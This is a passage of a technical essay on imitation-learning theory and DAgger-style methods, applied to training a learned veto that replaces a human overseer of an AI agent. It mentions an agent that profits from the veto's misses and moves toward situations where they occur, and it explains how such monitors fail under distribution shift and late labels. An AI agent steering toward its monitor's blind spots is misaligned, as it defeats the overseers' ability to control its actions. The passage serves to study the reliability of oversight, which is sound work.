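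If no situation is more than C times as common as before, then no set of situations is, including the set in which the veto errs. So ε_use ≤ Cε. Putting this into the linear bound gives an extra cost of at most uTCε. For a fixed agent the quadratic bound holds as well, so the smaller of the two applies:

J(π, V̂) ≤ J(π, V) + min(uTCε, T²ε).

Whether errors compound depends on C and on whether the model could represent the expert's rule. Theorists call a problem realizable if the model class, the set of rules the model could learn, contains the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

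| Regime | Realizable? | Density ratio C | Result of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | Enough data drives ε towards zero, so there is little to compound |
| Goldilocks | No | Finite | Extra cost of at most min(uTCε, T²ε) |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Extra cost of up to T²ε unless the learner can question the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, some error is unavoidable, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every situation that the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can then replace further questions to the expert. Their method, ALICE, runs the learned policy in the simulator to find the situations it reaches, then gives more weight to the expert's past decisions in those situations. One version does worse than the expert by at most uT(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated density ratios and ε is now the reweighted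 error rate. For a veto, this would mean reusing the overseer's past verdicts with new weights.

But a good overseer tends to make C infinite. In the staircase example, the robot is never on the top step in the record, so one miss is enough to take it to a state where the ratio's denominator is zero. An overseer who lets the robot get fairly close to the stairs before intervening leaves a more useful record than one who keeps it in the middle of the room.

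It is hard to say how common each regime is. Spencer and colleagues ran behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each, and the clones nearly matched the experts on most of them. On a simulated two-legged walker, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. The largest gap was on a simulated four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, and results varied widely between runs. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real applications such as self-driving cars.

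### When the agent changes

So far the agent has stayed the same. Now suppose a new policy π′ replaces it, either a different agent or the same one after more training. The fair comparison is between the new agent under the learned veto, J(π′, V̂), and the new agent under the human, J(π′, V). The training record still comes from d(π, V).

The quadratic bound no longer holds with the measured ε. Its proof relied on the first disagreement occurring in a situation drawn from the training distribution, and the new agent may leave that distribution before the veto has made any mistake. Someone could restore the bound by measuring the error rate while a human supervises the new agent, but that is the labour the learned veto was meant to save. What survives with the old ε is

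J(π′, V̂) ≤ J(π′, V) + uTCε, with C = max over x of d(π′, V̂)(x) / d(π, V)(x).

Suppose the veto always misses one particular dangerous proposal and makes no other errors. The old agent made this proposal once in 100,000 steps, so ε = 0.00001. The new agent makes it once in 100 steps, so C = 1,000. With u = 1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the limit rises from 0.01 to 10 bad steps per episode. The limit is exact here because the new agent makes the proposal ten times per episode and the veto misses it every time.

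If the old agent never made the proposal, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The proposal counts as part of the situation, so this can happen even in a state that the old agent visited every day. It would happen, for example, if a coding agent started using a new deployment tool in a familiar repository.

C describes the worst case, and reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards it. An agent that profits from the veto's misses, as the one in Road Runner did, moves towards the situations where they occur. A change unrelated to the veto's weaknesses would usually do less harm than Cε suggests.

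A veto may still work when C is infinite, and the Pong Blocker worked even on an agent rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But such success depends on how the classifier generalises, and the bound is not based on any assumption about that.

### Log loss and the case against the square

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra challenged the quadratic account by showing that behaviour cloning can avoid the extra factor of T. Their version trains with log loss, which penalises a model by −log p when it gave probability p to the expert's decision. These penalties add up over an episode, so minimising them means finding the rule that makes the recorded episodes as a whole most probable.

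Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem. Suppose the model class contains M rules, one of which is the expert's, and the record contains n independent episodes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n,

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The distributions here are over whole episodes, one under the expert and one under the learned policy. If total reward per episode lies between 0 and R, a policy copied from a deterministic expert loses at most about R × D². The horizon appears only through R.

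For a deterministic yes-or-no veto, a simple counting argument shows why. Call a rule bad if it would disagree with the overseer somewhere in at least a fraction p of episodes. The probability that a given bad rule matches all n recorded episodes is at most (1 − p)^n, which is less than e^(−pn). With M rules in the class, the probability that any bad rule matches the whole record is less than M × e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

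p = ln(M/δ)/n.

With a million candidate rules and δ = 1%, about 1,840 episodes bring p down to 1%, whether an episode has 100 steps or 100,000. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, T²ε. Longer episodes contain more verdicts, so the per-step error rate ε falls roughly as 1/T, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. A low p also helps with irreversible harms, because p limits the chance of even one error in an episode.

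The number of rules, M, must not grow with the horizon, T, which usually means using the same model at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower limit concerns learners that may need a separate rule for each state at each step, so ln(M) grows with T and the second factor of T returns. ln(M) is also large for neural networks. A network with 10,000 32-bit parameters has an ln(M) of about 220,000, so the 1% guarantee would require 22 million episodes. Networks often generalise far better than such counts imply, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

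Foster, Block and Misra also varied the horizon in experiments. The gap between the clone and the expert did not grow as the horizon lengthened, and on Atari it shrank slightly. This is evidence that compounding is not inevitable. The result fits Spencer and colleagues' finding that standard benchmarks mostly belong to the easy regime, so it does not settle what happens when the model cannot represent the expert.

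*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that in practice a learner often cannot match the expert exactly, for instance because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. A learned veto has the same difficulty if the overseer remembers the last minute and the classifier sees only one image. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if some rule in the learner's class is within a squared distance m of the expert's, training with log loss can select one whose squared distance is about m × T. They prove that every method that adds up a loss step by step has this problem in the worst case. A different kind of estimator avoids it, but takes too much computation to use in practice.

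Interaction with the expert may also help a model that is too small to copy everything the expert does. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies learners that try to match the expert's total reward without reproducing every choice, and finds that interactive learners can do this with fewer parameters. A model that imitates vetoes can also differ from the overseer on some choices, because many disagreements over harmless actions don't affect safety.

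Human error is a further difficulty, because the theorem compares the learner with whoever produced the record, lapses included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how well a learner can match a clean expert when the record comes from a noisy one, who acts at random with probability η at each step. For a learner with only a fixed record, the number of episodes needed can grow as (1 − η)^−(T+2). At T = 1,000, this factor is 2.7 when η is 0.1% and about 24,000 when η is 1%. The chance that an expert completes an episode without a slip shrinks exponentially with the episode's length, so a record of long episodes contains hardly any clean ones.

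If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert about situations the learner reaches, the number of rounds grows no faster than the square of T. Sriraman and colleagues tested this idea on language models learning arithmetic from a teacher. Interactive training did much better than cloning at adding 31 numbers modulo 7 when 20% of the teacher's outputs were corrupted, but the two methods did about equally well when the outputs were clean. The result with corrupted outputs may matter more for vetoes, because overseers also make mistakes, as in the Road Runner labels.

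None of the positive results applies when the agent changes. The counting argument eliminates bad rules by testing them on the same kind of episodes as those in use. Two rules may agree on everything the old agent proposed but disagree about the new agent's proposals, and no amount of data from the old agent can distinguish them. This is true even if one is exactly the overseer's rule and the training loss is zero.

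### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

The log-loss theorem and the quadratic bound both count any difference from the expert's action as an error, which makes sense for verdicts or words but less sense for a steering angle. A model that steers 3.01 degrees where the expert steered 3.00 has made an error, and it will make one at almost every step, so ε is close to 1 and the bound T²ε is useless. Theorists instead measure the distance between the actions, and by that measure errors can grow much faster.

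*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a model's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is about 17,000 times larger after 200 steps. The result holds even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably.

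In the proof, the learner could be in either of two worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations destabilises one of the worlds, and small errors there grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that sending no control signal led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy they tried.

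The theorem covers every learning algorithm that uses only expert data and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state. More complicated policies can avoid the compounding error, and so can ordinary cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. But if the system is unstable without control, no algorithm can avoid it without interaction or different data.

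Errors are easier to bound for a learned veto than for a learned controller, because the veto outputs only yes or no, even when the agent's actions are continuous. When the veto agrees with the human, exactly the same action goes ahead, so the quadratic bound still holds if the agent and the replacement rule are fixed. This guarantee no longer applies if a model also learns the replacement action from the human's corrections, because that model is a controller with continuous outputs.

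Engineers have several ways to limit compounding errors in continuous control. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses dividing the range of actions into a finite set, which makes exact agreement with the expert possible but introduces some rounding error. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study action chunking and exploratory data collection. In action chunking, the model predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the system again. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback.

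For systems that aren't, they add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so the record shows how the expert corrects small deviations. In tests on a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as repeatedly consulting the expert. On a simulated humanoid, repeatedly consulting the expert could work worse, partly because an early learned policy led to unhelpful situations.

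Engineers could improve the record of a human's vetoes the same way, by sometimes carrying out the safe replacement when the human would have allowed the agent's action, to record what tends to follow a false alarm. They could also record what follows a miss by deliberately carrying out blocked actions, but outside a simulator that would defeat the purpose of having an overseer.

It is less clear why action chunking works in practice. A common explanation, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this and other explanations on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a policy that chooses a new action at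 every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. This delayed policy did as well or better, even though it doesn't reduce the number of decisions. They conclude that acting on older observations reduces compounding error, and that chunking also brings some of the benefits of averaging several models.

In their data, the human's action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, rather than the current one. If overseers react with a similar delay, a classifier given only the current state can't represent their veto rule, so the log-loss theorem, which assumes realizability, doesn't apply.

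## DAgger: asking the human about states the system reaches

The linear bound, uTε_use, depends on how often a learned veto is wrong in the situations its own decisions lead to. Its error rate on the expert's data can be a poor guide to this. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a model trained to copy a teacher's decisions. The model disagreed with the teacher 1.6% of the time on states from the teacher's play, but 22.7% of the time on states from its own play. Retraining it on the teacher's choices in those states cut the second figure to 14.9%, although some of the gain may have come simply from having more data.

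That retraining amounts to one round of DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and Bagnell introduced with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011.

### The algorithm line by line

DAgger needs an expert π* who can say what to do in any state, including states the expert would never have entered.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any first policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixture π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step, the expert picks the action with probability β_i, and the learner π̂_i picks it otherwise.
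3. Run π_i for one or more episodes of T steps.
4. Label every state that came up with the action the expert would choose there, even if the learner's action was the one that went ahead.
5. Add these labels to D, keeping all the earlier ones.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_(i+1), on the whole of D and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever policy does best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop to zero at once or shrink gradually. The expert's help in early rounds stops a bad policy from filling the dataset with states that no competent policy would reach. But the expert acts in up to a fraction Tβ_i of the episodes, so β_i has to fall well below 1/T before the data represent the learner's own behaviour.

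Keeping the old labels matters because a model trained only on the latest round could forget how to handle states that its current policy avoids, as the Pong agent forgot the forbidden zone.

### No-regret learning

The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of prediction in rounds. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and then finds out its loss. The loss function can change arbitrarily between rounds. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A method is called no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero or below as the rounds continue.

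In DAgger, the loss ℓ_i(π) is the rate at which π's choices differ from the expert's on the states from round i. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. Ross and colleagues use the fact that this is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, a condition that many linear models meet and neural networks generally don't. The argument below leaves out the mixing with the expert.

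1. ℓ_i(π̂_i) is the error of round i's policy on states that it reached itself.
2. The average of these errors over N rounds is at most ε_N + γ_N, where γ_N is the regret and ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight.
3. The smallest of N numbers is never more than their average.
4. So at least one of the N policies has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

Putting this into the linear bound gives

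J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

The regret γ_N falls roughly as 1/N, so after about uT rounds its contribution no longer grows with the horizon. This assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With a few per round, the theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is a million when u = 1 and T = 1,000. Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments, so the theorem does not explain why DAgger works so quickly in practice.

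The remaining term, ε_N, is the error of the best model in the class on all the collected data:

ε_N = min over π in the class of (1/N) × [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)].

Running more rounds of DAgger does not eliminate the error that the best model in the class makes on the combined data. This error is positive if the class is too simple, if the model's input leaves out something the expert used, or if the expert labeled identical states differently. It can also be larger than the error on the expert's own data, because a model that fits the expert's episodes may be unable to also fit the unusual states that early policies reach.

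DAgger still trains the model to reproduce the expert's choices, so a small model limits how well it works. In the experiments in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, DAgger did worse than an interactive method that aims only to match the expert's total reward, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

### The racing and Mario experiments

In Ross and colleagues' first experiment, a human provided the steering for a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The learner was a linear model that set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

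Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that ends with a random mixture of policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In the second experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the internal state of Super Mario Bros. and simulate the results of its actions. The learner used only features of the screen and its recent actions to decide whether to press each of four buttons. Each round added 5,000 labelled states. The score was the average distance Mario travelled on stages about 4,250 units long.

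Behaviour cloning stopped improving early. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, and the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its data never showed how to get free. DAgger reached 2,980 units when the expert controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the expert freed Mario, which produced more varied data. Still, 3,030 units is only about 70% of a stage, which is unsurprising for a linear model copying a planner that had more information.

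They also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the guess for the previous letter as part of the input. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous guess is a small part of the input, so a wrong one doesn't make the next input much less familiar.

A more recent experiment kept the number of labels fixed and varied which states were labeled. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The arm succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes when its 26,373 labels came from the teacher's episodes, and in 87.8% when the same number of labels included states the student had reached.

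### DAgger for a veto

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger for policies that choose actions. Adapted to a veto, it could work like this.

1. A human oversees the agent, and engineers train a first veto, V̂₁, on the record.
2. The agent runs under V̂_i without the human. Software logs each state, the proposed action and the veto's verdict.
3. The human goes through the log and labels each proposal "allow" or "block", without relying on the veto's verdict.
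4. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier ones, train V̂_(i+1) and choose its threshold again.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the veto that agrees best with the human on a fresh run.

The human has to label the blocked proposals too, or the data will never correct a false alarm.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with a staircase. The overseer reviews 10,000 proposed moves, of which 100 would take the robot onto the stairs. V̂₁ catches 98% of such moves in held-out data. In use, however, V̂₁ sometimes vetoes a safe move, and the robot instead goes through a side door onto a loading dock with an unguarded edge. The robot never visited the dock while the human was overseeing it.

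| | Where the robot was | Proposals | Dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, under V̂₁ | Corridor | 9,600 | 96 | 2 |
| | Loading dock | 400 | 20 | 15 |
| Round 2, under V̂₂ | Corridor | 9,000 | 90 | 2 |
| | Loading dock | 900 | 45 | 4 |
| | Ramp beyond the dock | 100 | 5 | 3 |

In round 1, the veto misses 17 of 116 dangerous moves, or 15%, although its miss rate in the corridor is still about 2%. The human labels the log, which adds 20 "block" and 380 "allow" examples from the dock. Another 10,000 labels from human-supervised operation would have added no examples from the dock.

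V̂₂ handles the dock much better. The robot now falls off less often, so it stays there longer and sometimes reaches a ramp, where the veto again has no examples. The labels from round 2 will cover the ramp. The overall miss rate is 9 in 140, or 6%. DAgger takes several rounds because improving the veto in one region can let the robot reach another that the training data doesn't cover.

For a fixed agent, the guarantee applies directly, where ε_N is the error of the best veto in the class on all the logs. Like ε, ε_N can be small even when the miss rate is high. The agent can also learn between rounds, because a no-regret method allows the losses to change arbitrarily. But the guarantee then covers only the average over the rounds, and the veto that did best may have done so with an earlier version of the agent.

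### Labelling after the event

People find it hard to give steering commands for a vehicle that isn't following them. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, note that constant switching between the policy and the expert can make the system oscillate, making it hard for the expert to give corrections. Labelling a recording avoids the switching, but Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, mention that it can produce inconsistent labels. A driver normally adjusts the wheel according to how the car responds, which isn't possible with a recording.

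An allow-or-block label is easier to give afterwards because the log already contains the action to be judged. The labeller can pause, review the preceding minute or ask a colleague, and doesn't have to work out how far to turn the wheel. This advantage disappears if the model also has to learn the replacement action.

Labelling afterwards introduces hindsight. Someone who knows that the robot fell may block a proposal that looked harmless at the time, and the veto will then learn to block similar proposals that are harmless. *VLX-Go* (2026) reports a related problem with a robot trained to follow a person. The teacher program always had the person's position, so its labels directed the robot to keep chasing even when the person was out of the camera's view. Training on those labels taught the robot to accelerate with nothing to follow, and collisions rose sharply until the developers filtered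 out the labels. For a veto, a simple precaution is to show the labeller the log only up to the moment of the proposal.

Labelling after the event cannot prevent the first harm. In the example, the robot drove off the dock 15 times before anyone labelled a proposal there. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator, and perhaps for a coding agent working on a disposable copy of its files. Elsewhere, a human could watch live and block the bad proposals that the veto model misses. The data would then include those proposals but not the states that would have followed them, and the human would again have to oversee the system full time.

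### What a label costs

Whether DAgger saves human effort depends on how that effort is measured. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures it in whole episodes. The paper proves that if the model class contains the expert's rule and uses the same parameters at every step, asking the expert questions cannot, in general, improve on behaviour cloning. Its counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and mistakes in it are easy to recover from.

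Interaction can fail to help, for example when one episode in 1,000 starts in a situation that calls for an unusual action. A learner running the task itself meets that situation no more often than one watching the expert, so after 100 episodes neither is likely to know what to do. Foster and colleagues add that interaction can still help when each step has its own policy, and that their result may not account for practical difficulties such as a model class that doesn't contain the expert.

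Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. In their version of DAgger, called STAGGER, the learner runs one episode, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert about that state and updates its policy immediately. With n labels and M candidate policies, the extra cost is at most about

uT × ln(M)/n.

Suppose the price of an interactive label is k times that of a label from an ordinary demonstration. The same budget then buys kn/T demonstrated episodes, and the guarantee for behaviour cloning becomes roughly RT × ln(M)/(kn), where R is the range of the total cost per episode. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if k is well below R/u. If the total cost of an episode can reach 1,000 and one mistake adds at most 5, R/u is 200, so interactive labels are worth buying even at dozens of times the price. If one mistake can add the full 1,000, R/u is 1 and STAGGER no longer has a guaranteed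 advantage.

The two results are compatible because a full episode contains many labels that arrive too late to affect the policy that generated it, and Li and Zhang avoid collecting them. On four simulated control tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, STAGGER generally matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, with smaller gains on the easier tasks. The experts were neural networks, so the experiment did not measure how much more effort an interactive label takes a person.

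Li and Zhang also show why it helps to begin with ordinary demonstrations. In an artificial problem modelled on driving along a cliff, a learner that only asks the expert questions keeps falling off before it has seen much of the road, while a learner with only demonstrations does not find out how to leave a rest area that the expert never enters. Combining the two solves the problem with far fewer labels. DAgger for a veto would likewise start with a period of human oversight.

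For a veto, k may be close to 1, since judging a logged proposal takes about as much work as judging a live one. But few proposals are dangerous, so finding dangerous examples by random sampling would be as slow as watching an agent that has already mastered Pong. The theory's saving in human effort applies to overall error. Reducing misses with little human effort also requires a good rule for choosing which states to ask about.

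### Adding noise instead of asking

Some methods create data about recovering from mistakes without asking the expert more questions. DART, an older one, adds noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues did. Engineers have to choose the amount of noise, and the expert has to control a system that keeps deviating from their commands.

Wang and Kantor's method, from September 2026, adds the noise in software after the expert has corrected the robot normally. It compares the policy's predictions with the recorded corrections to estimate how far the policy tends to stray. It then generates new starting states within that distance of the recorded path and labels each with a smooth movement back to the path.

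They tested this on a simulated three-link arm reaching past obstacles, with a path planner standing in for the human. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Adding the planner's corrections raised this to 87.3% after five rounds, and adding calibrated noise as well raised it to 89.3%. The noise increased the success rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the rounds. Calibrated noise did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which they could identify only by trying several. The best level was high in the first round and much lower by the fourth, and too much noise made later policies worse.

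In a more realistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, two rounds of corrections alone left the success rate at 58%, the same as with behaviour cloning. With calibrated noise, the success rate was 69% after the first round and 63% after the second, but the standard errors were four to five points.

In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) use no corrections. They alter the robot's reading of its own joint positions in existing demonstrations, then train the robot to rejoin the demonstrated movement a few steps later, without prescribing its path back. This improved average success across 51 simulated manipulation tasks.

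These methods can label the new states automatically because a robot that has drifted slightly should usually return to its path. Copying labels is riskier for vetoes, because a small change in state can change the correct verdict. Moving a robot ten centimetres closer to the edge of a dock may turn an "allow" into a "block", and copying the old label would then train the model to allow an action the human would block. For vetoes, it is safer to use noise to generate situations in a simulator and have a human label them.

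### Teachers for language models

Language models that act as agents face the same problem, because a coding agent's early mistake changes what it reads afterwards. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, the students, to fix software bugs, with a larger model as their teacher. On each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, chosen at random, with the teacher chosen less often over time. The teacher labelled every turn. The table shows the share of real software issues each student resolved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

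| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful episodes | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student always in control, teacher scores each word | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Both students are far weaker than current coding agents, but the comparison between training methods is still informative. Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student differed from the teacher on states the student had reached. With plain imitation, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Leaving the student in control from the start worked poorly early on, because its first attempts failed before reaching any useful states. Li and Zhang describe the same cold start.

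In another version, the student starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) explains that the finished work can then be tested automatically, which is difficult when the expert supplies only single steps. The method loses DAgger's no-regret guarantee because the expert's actions lead to the states after the handover. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a similar scheme resolved 24.5% and 27.3% of issues, fewer than DAgger but more than the other methods.

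The teacher can also be the same model with more information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) let a model attempt a problem, then gave a copy of it feedback such as error logs or a correct solution. The copy acted as teacher on the states the original had visited, giving a probability for every possible next word instead of a single choice. After five hours of training on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier way of learning from the same kind of teacher and 71.1% for reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong scores.

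A reviewer who knows how an incident ended could train a veto model in a similar way. Labelling a command that deleted a database "block" would help the model catch similar commands if the command's text showed the danger, but would mostly produce false alarms if nothing in the log distinguished it from a routine command.

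## HG-DAgger and what human interventions leave out

DAgger collects steering commands from people who are not fully in control of the vehicle, and Kelly and colleagues explain how this makes the labels less accurate. If the learner does all the driving (β = 0), the expert gets no feedback because their steering never reaches the wheels. If control passes back and forth at random, the car follows only some of the expert's commands, which feels like a lag in the steering. People adapt to the lag by steering differently, and the model learns the distorted steering. Similarly, pilots who know that an automatic system is limiting their control of the aircraft tend to overcorrect, and pilot and system end up working against each other.

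A higher β gives the expert more control, but at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again, and Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to choose a good value in advance. Labelling recordings avoids the lag but takes a lot of work. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that 30 seconds of a robot arm controlled 20 times a second contains 600 states, and a person would have to estimate how the arm should have moved in each one.

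In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the human decides when to take full control and how long to keep it, whereas in a robot-gated method the machine decides when to ask the human to step in.

### The gate and the recovery data

Engineers first train a policy, called the novice, on ordinary demonstrations. The novice then drives while a human supervises and takes over to rescue it when necessary. After each round, the engineers retrain the novice on the demonstrations and the human's steering from all the rescues so far, but not on the novice's own driving.

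Let P be the permitted set, which contains every state the human considers safe. The gate g(x) is 0 if state x is in P and 1 if it is not. In round i, the human and the novice together follow the policy

π_i(x_t) = g(x_t) π_H(x_t) + (1 − g(x_t)) π_N(o_t),

where π_H is the human's policy and π_N the novice's. The human responds to the full state x_t, but the novice receives only an observation o_t, such as distances to the lane edges and the nearest cars. The human may therefore take over because of something the novice can't detect.

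P exists only in the human's judgement, and safety during training depends on that judgement being fast. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

### The doubt threshold

HG-DAgger also produces a measure of risk. The novice is an ensemble of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues call the amount of disagreement between them "doubt". They define it as

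d(o_t) = ‖diag(C_t)‖₂,

where C_t is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The novice outputs a steering angle and a speed, so doubt is the square root of (variance in steering)² + (variance in speed)².

Each time the human takes over, the software logs the novice's doubt at that moment. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it is the mean of the last ten values. The average uses only later takeovers because the novice by then is close to the final one. The estimated safe set contains every state in which doubt is at most τ.

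### The driving study

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road where the novice had to weave between stationary cars, placed about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. The novice first trained on 10,000 labels from a human driver, and five further rounds added up to 2,000 each. The last round of HG-DAgger added fewer because the human seldom needed to take over by then.

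In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the novice's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag in the steering had begun to degrade the labels.

They then started the trained novice from difficult positions inside and outside the estimated safe set. From inside, the novice collided once per 1,650 metres and left the road equally often. From outside, it collided once per 133 metres and left the road once per 83 metres, rates about 12 and 20 times higher. Part of this difference may have been easy to detect, because the starting positions ranged up to 6 metres either side of the centre line and the two lanes together were only 6 metres wide, so some starts were apparently off the road already.

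A smaller test used a real car and simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues caution that the small amount of data limits the results' statistical significance, and present them only as a reason for further tests. The collision rates imply that the behaviour cloning and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without one.

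HG-DAgger uses the human's gate to train a better driver, and it keeps only τ from the gate itself, the average doubt over a set of human takeovers. Kelly and colleagues suggest that τ could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller, but it would be a poor replacement for the human. If the doubt values are spread fairly evenly around the average, doubt was below τ at roughly half of those takeovers, and a gate that acted only above τ would have done nothing. Doubt also measures unfamiliarity, so it can be low when the novice is wrong in a familiar place.

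### Gaps in the intervention record

To learn a veto, an engineer could train a classifier directly on the human's gating decisions, using logs like those from HG-DAgger, but such logs lack three kinds of information.

Intervention logs don't record what would have happened if the human had not intervened, so they can't be used to identify unnecessary interventions. Teegavarapu and colleagues could check this in their simulated tasks, where they could score any action. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Someone guarding against catastrophes may do better, but this can't be checked from an ordinary log.

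The logs also lack explicit labels for the time when the human does nothing, and inaction is ambiguous. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervising a simulated car sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see if it would recover. The paper suggests that people also become less attentive as the policy improves and they come to trust it.

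The labels just before a late takeover are often wrong. Suppose an agent acts ten times a second and the overseer needs 0.5 seconds to react. By the time the overseer steps in, the agent has taken five actions that deserved a veto, and all five are logged as allowed. If each takeover adds one step correctly marked "block", then after 120 interventions the log contains 120 of those and 600 steps wrongly marked "allow".

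If those 720 steps look alike to the classifier, the best score it can learn for them is 120/720, or about 0.17, so a threshold of 0.5 would let them all through. If the classifier can distinguish the takeover step from the five before it, it learns to block as late as the human did.

Testing on held-out data from the same log won't expose the problem. The 600 wrong labels make up only 1.7% of the 36,000 steps in an hour of operation. A veto that correctly blocked all 720 dangerous steps would appear to raise 600 false alarms.

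Moving every label back by 0.5 seconds helps only if reaction times are constant. If the overseer reacted in 0.2 seconds, the shift would turn three harmless steps into "block" examples. If the overseer took a full second, five dangerous steps would still be marked "allow". The Atari experiment avoided this problem by having the overseer judge each action before it ran, but a moving car can't be paused for each judgment.

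### Treating silence as weak approval

In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed learning from the silent stretches as well. They assume that the human lets the robot continue as long as its behaviour is good enough, even if the human would have acted differently. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a cost Q(s,a) for each action in each state, subject to three rules:

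- If the human stayed silent, Q(s,a) should be at most a fixed limit B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, Q(s,a) should be above B.
- While the human is in control, the human's action should cost less than any alternative.

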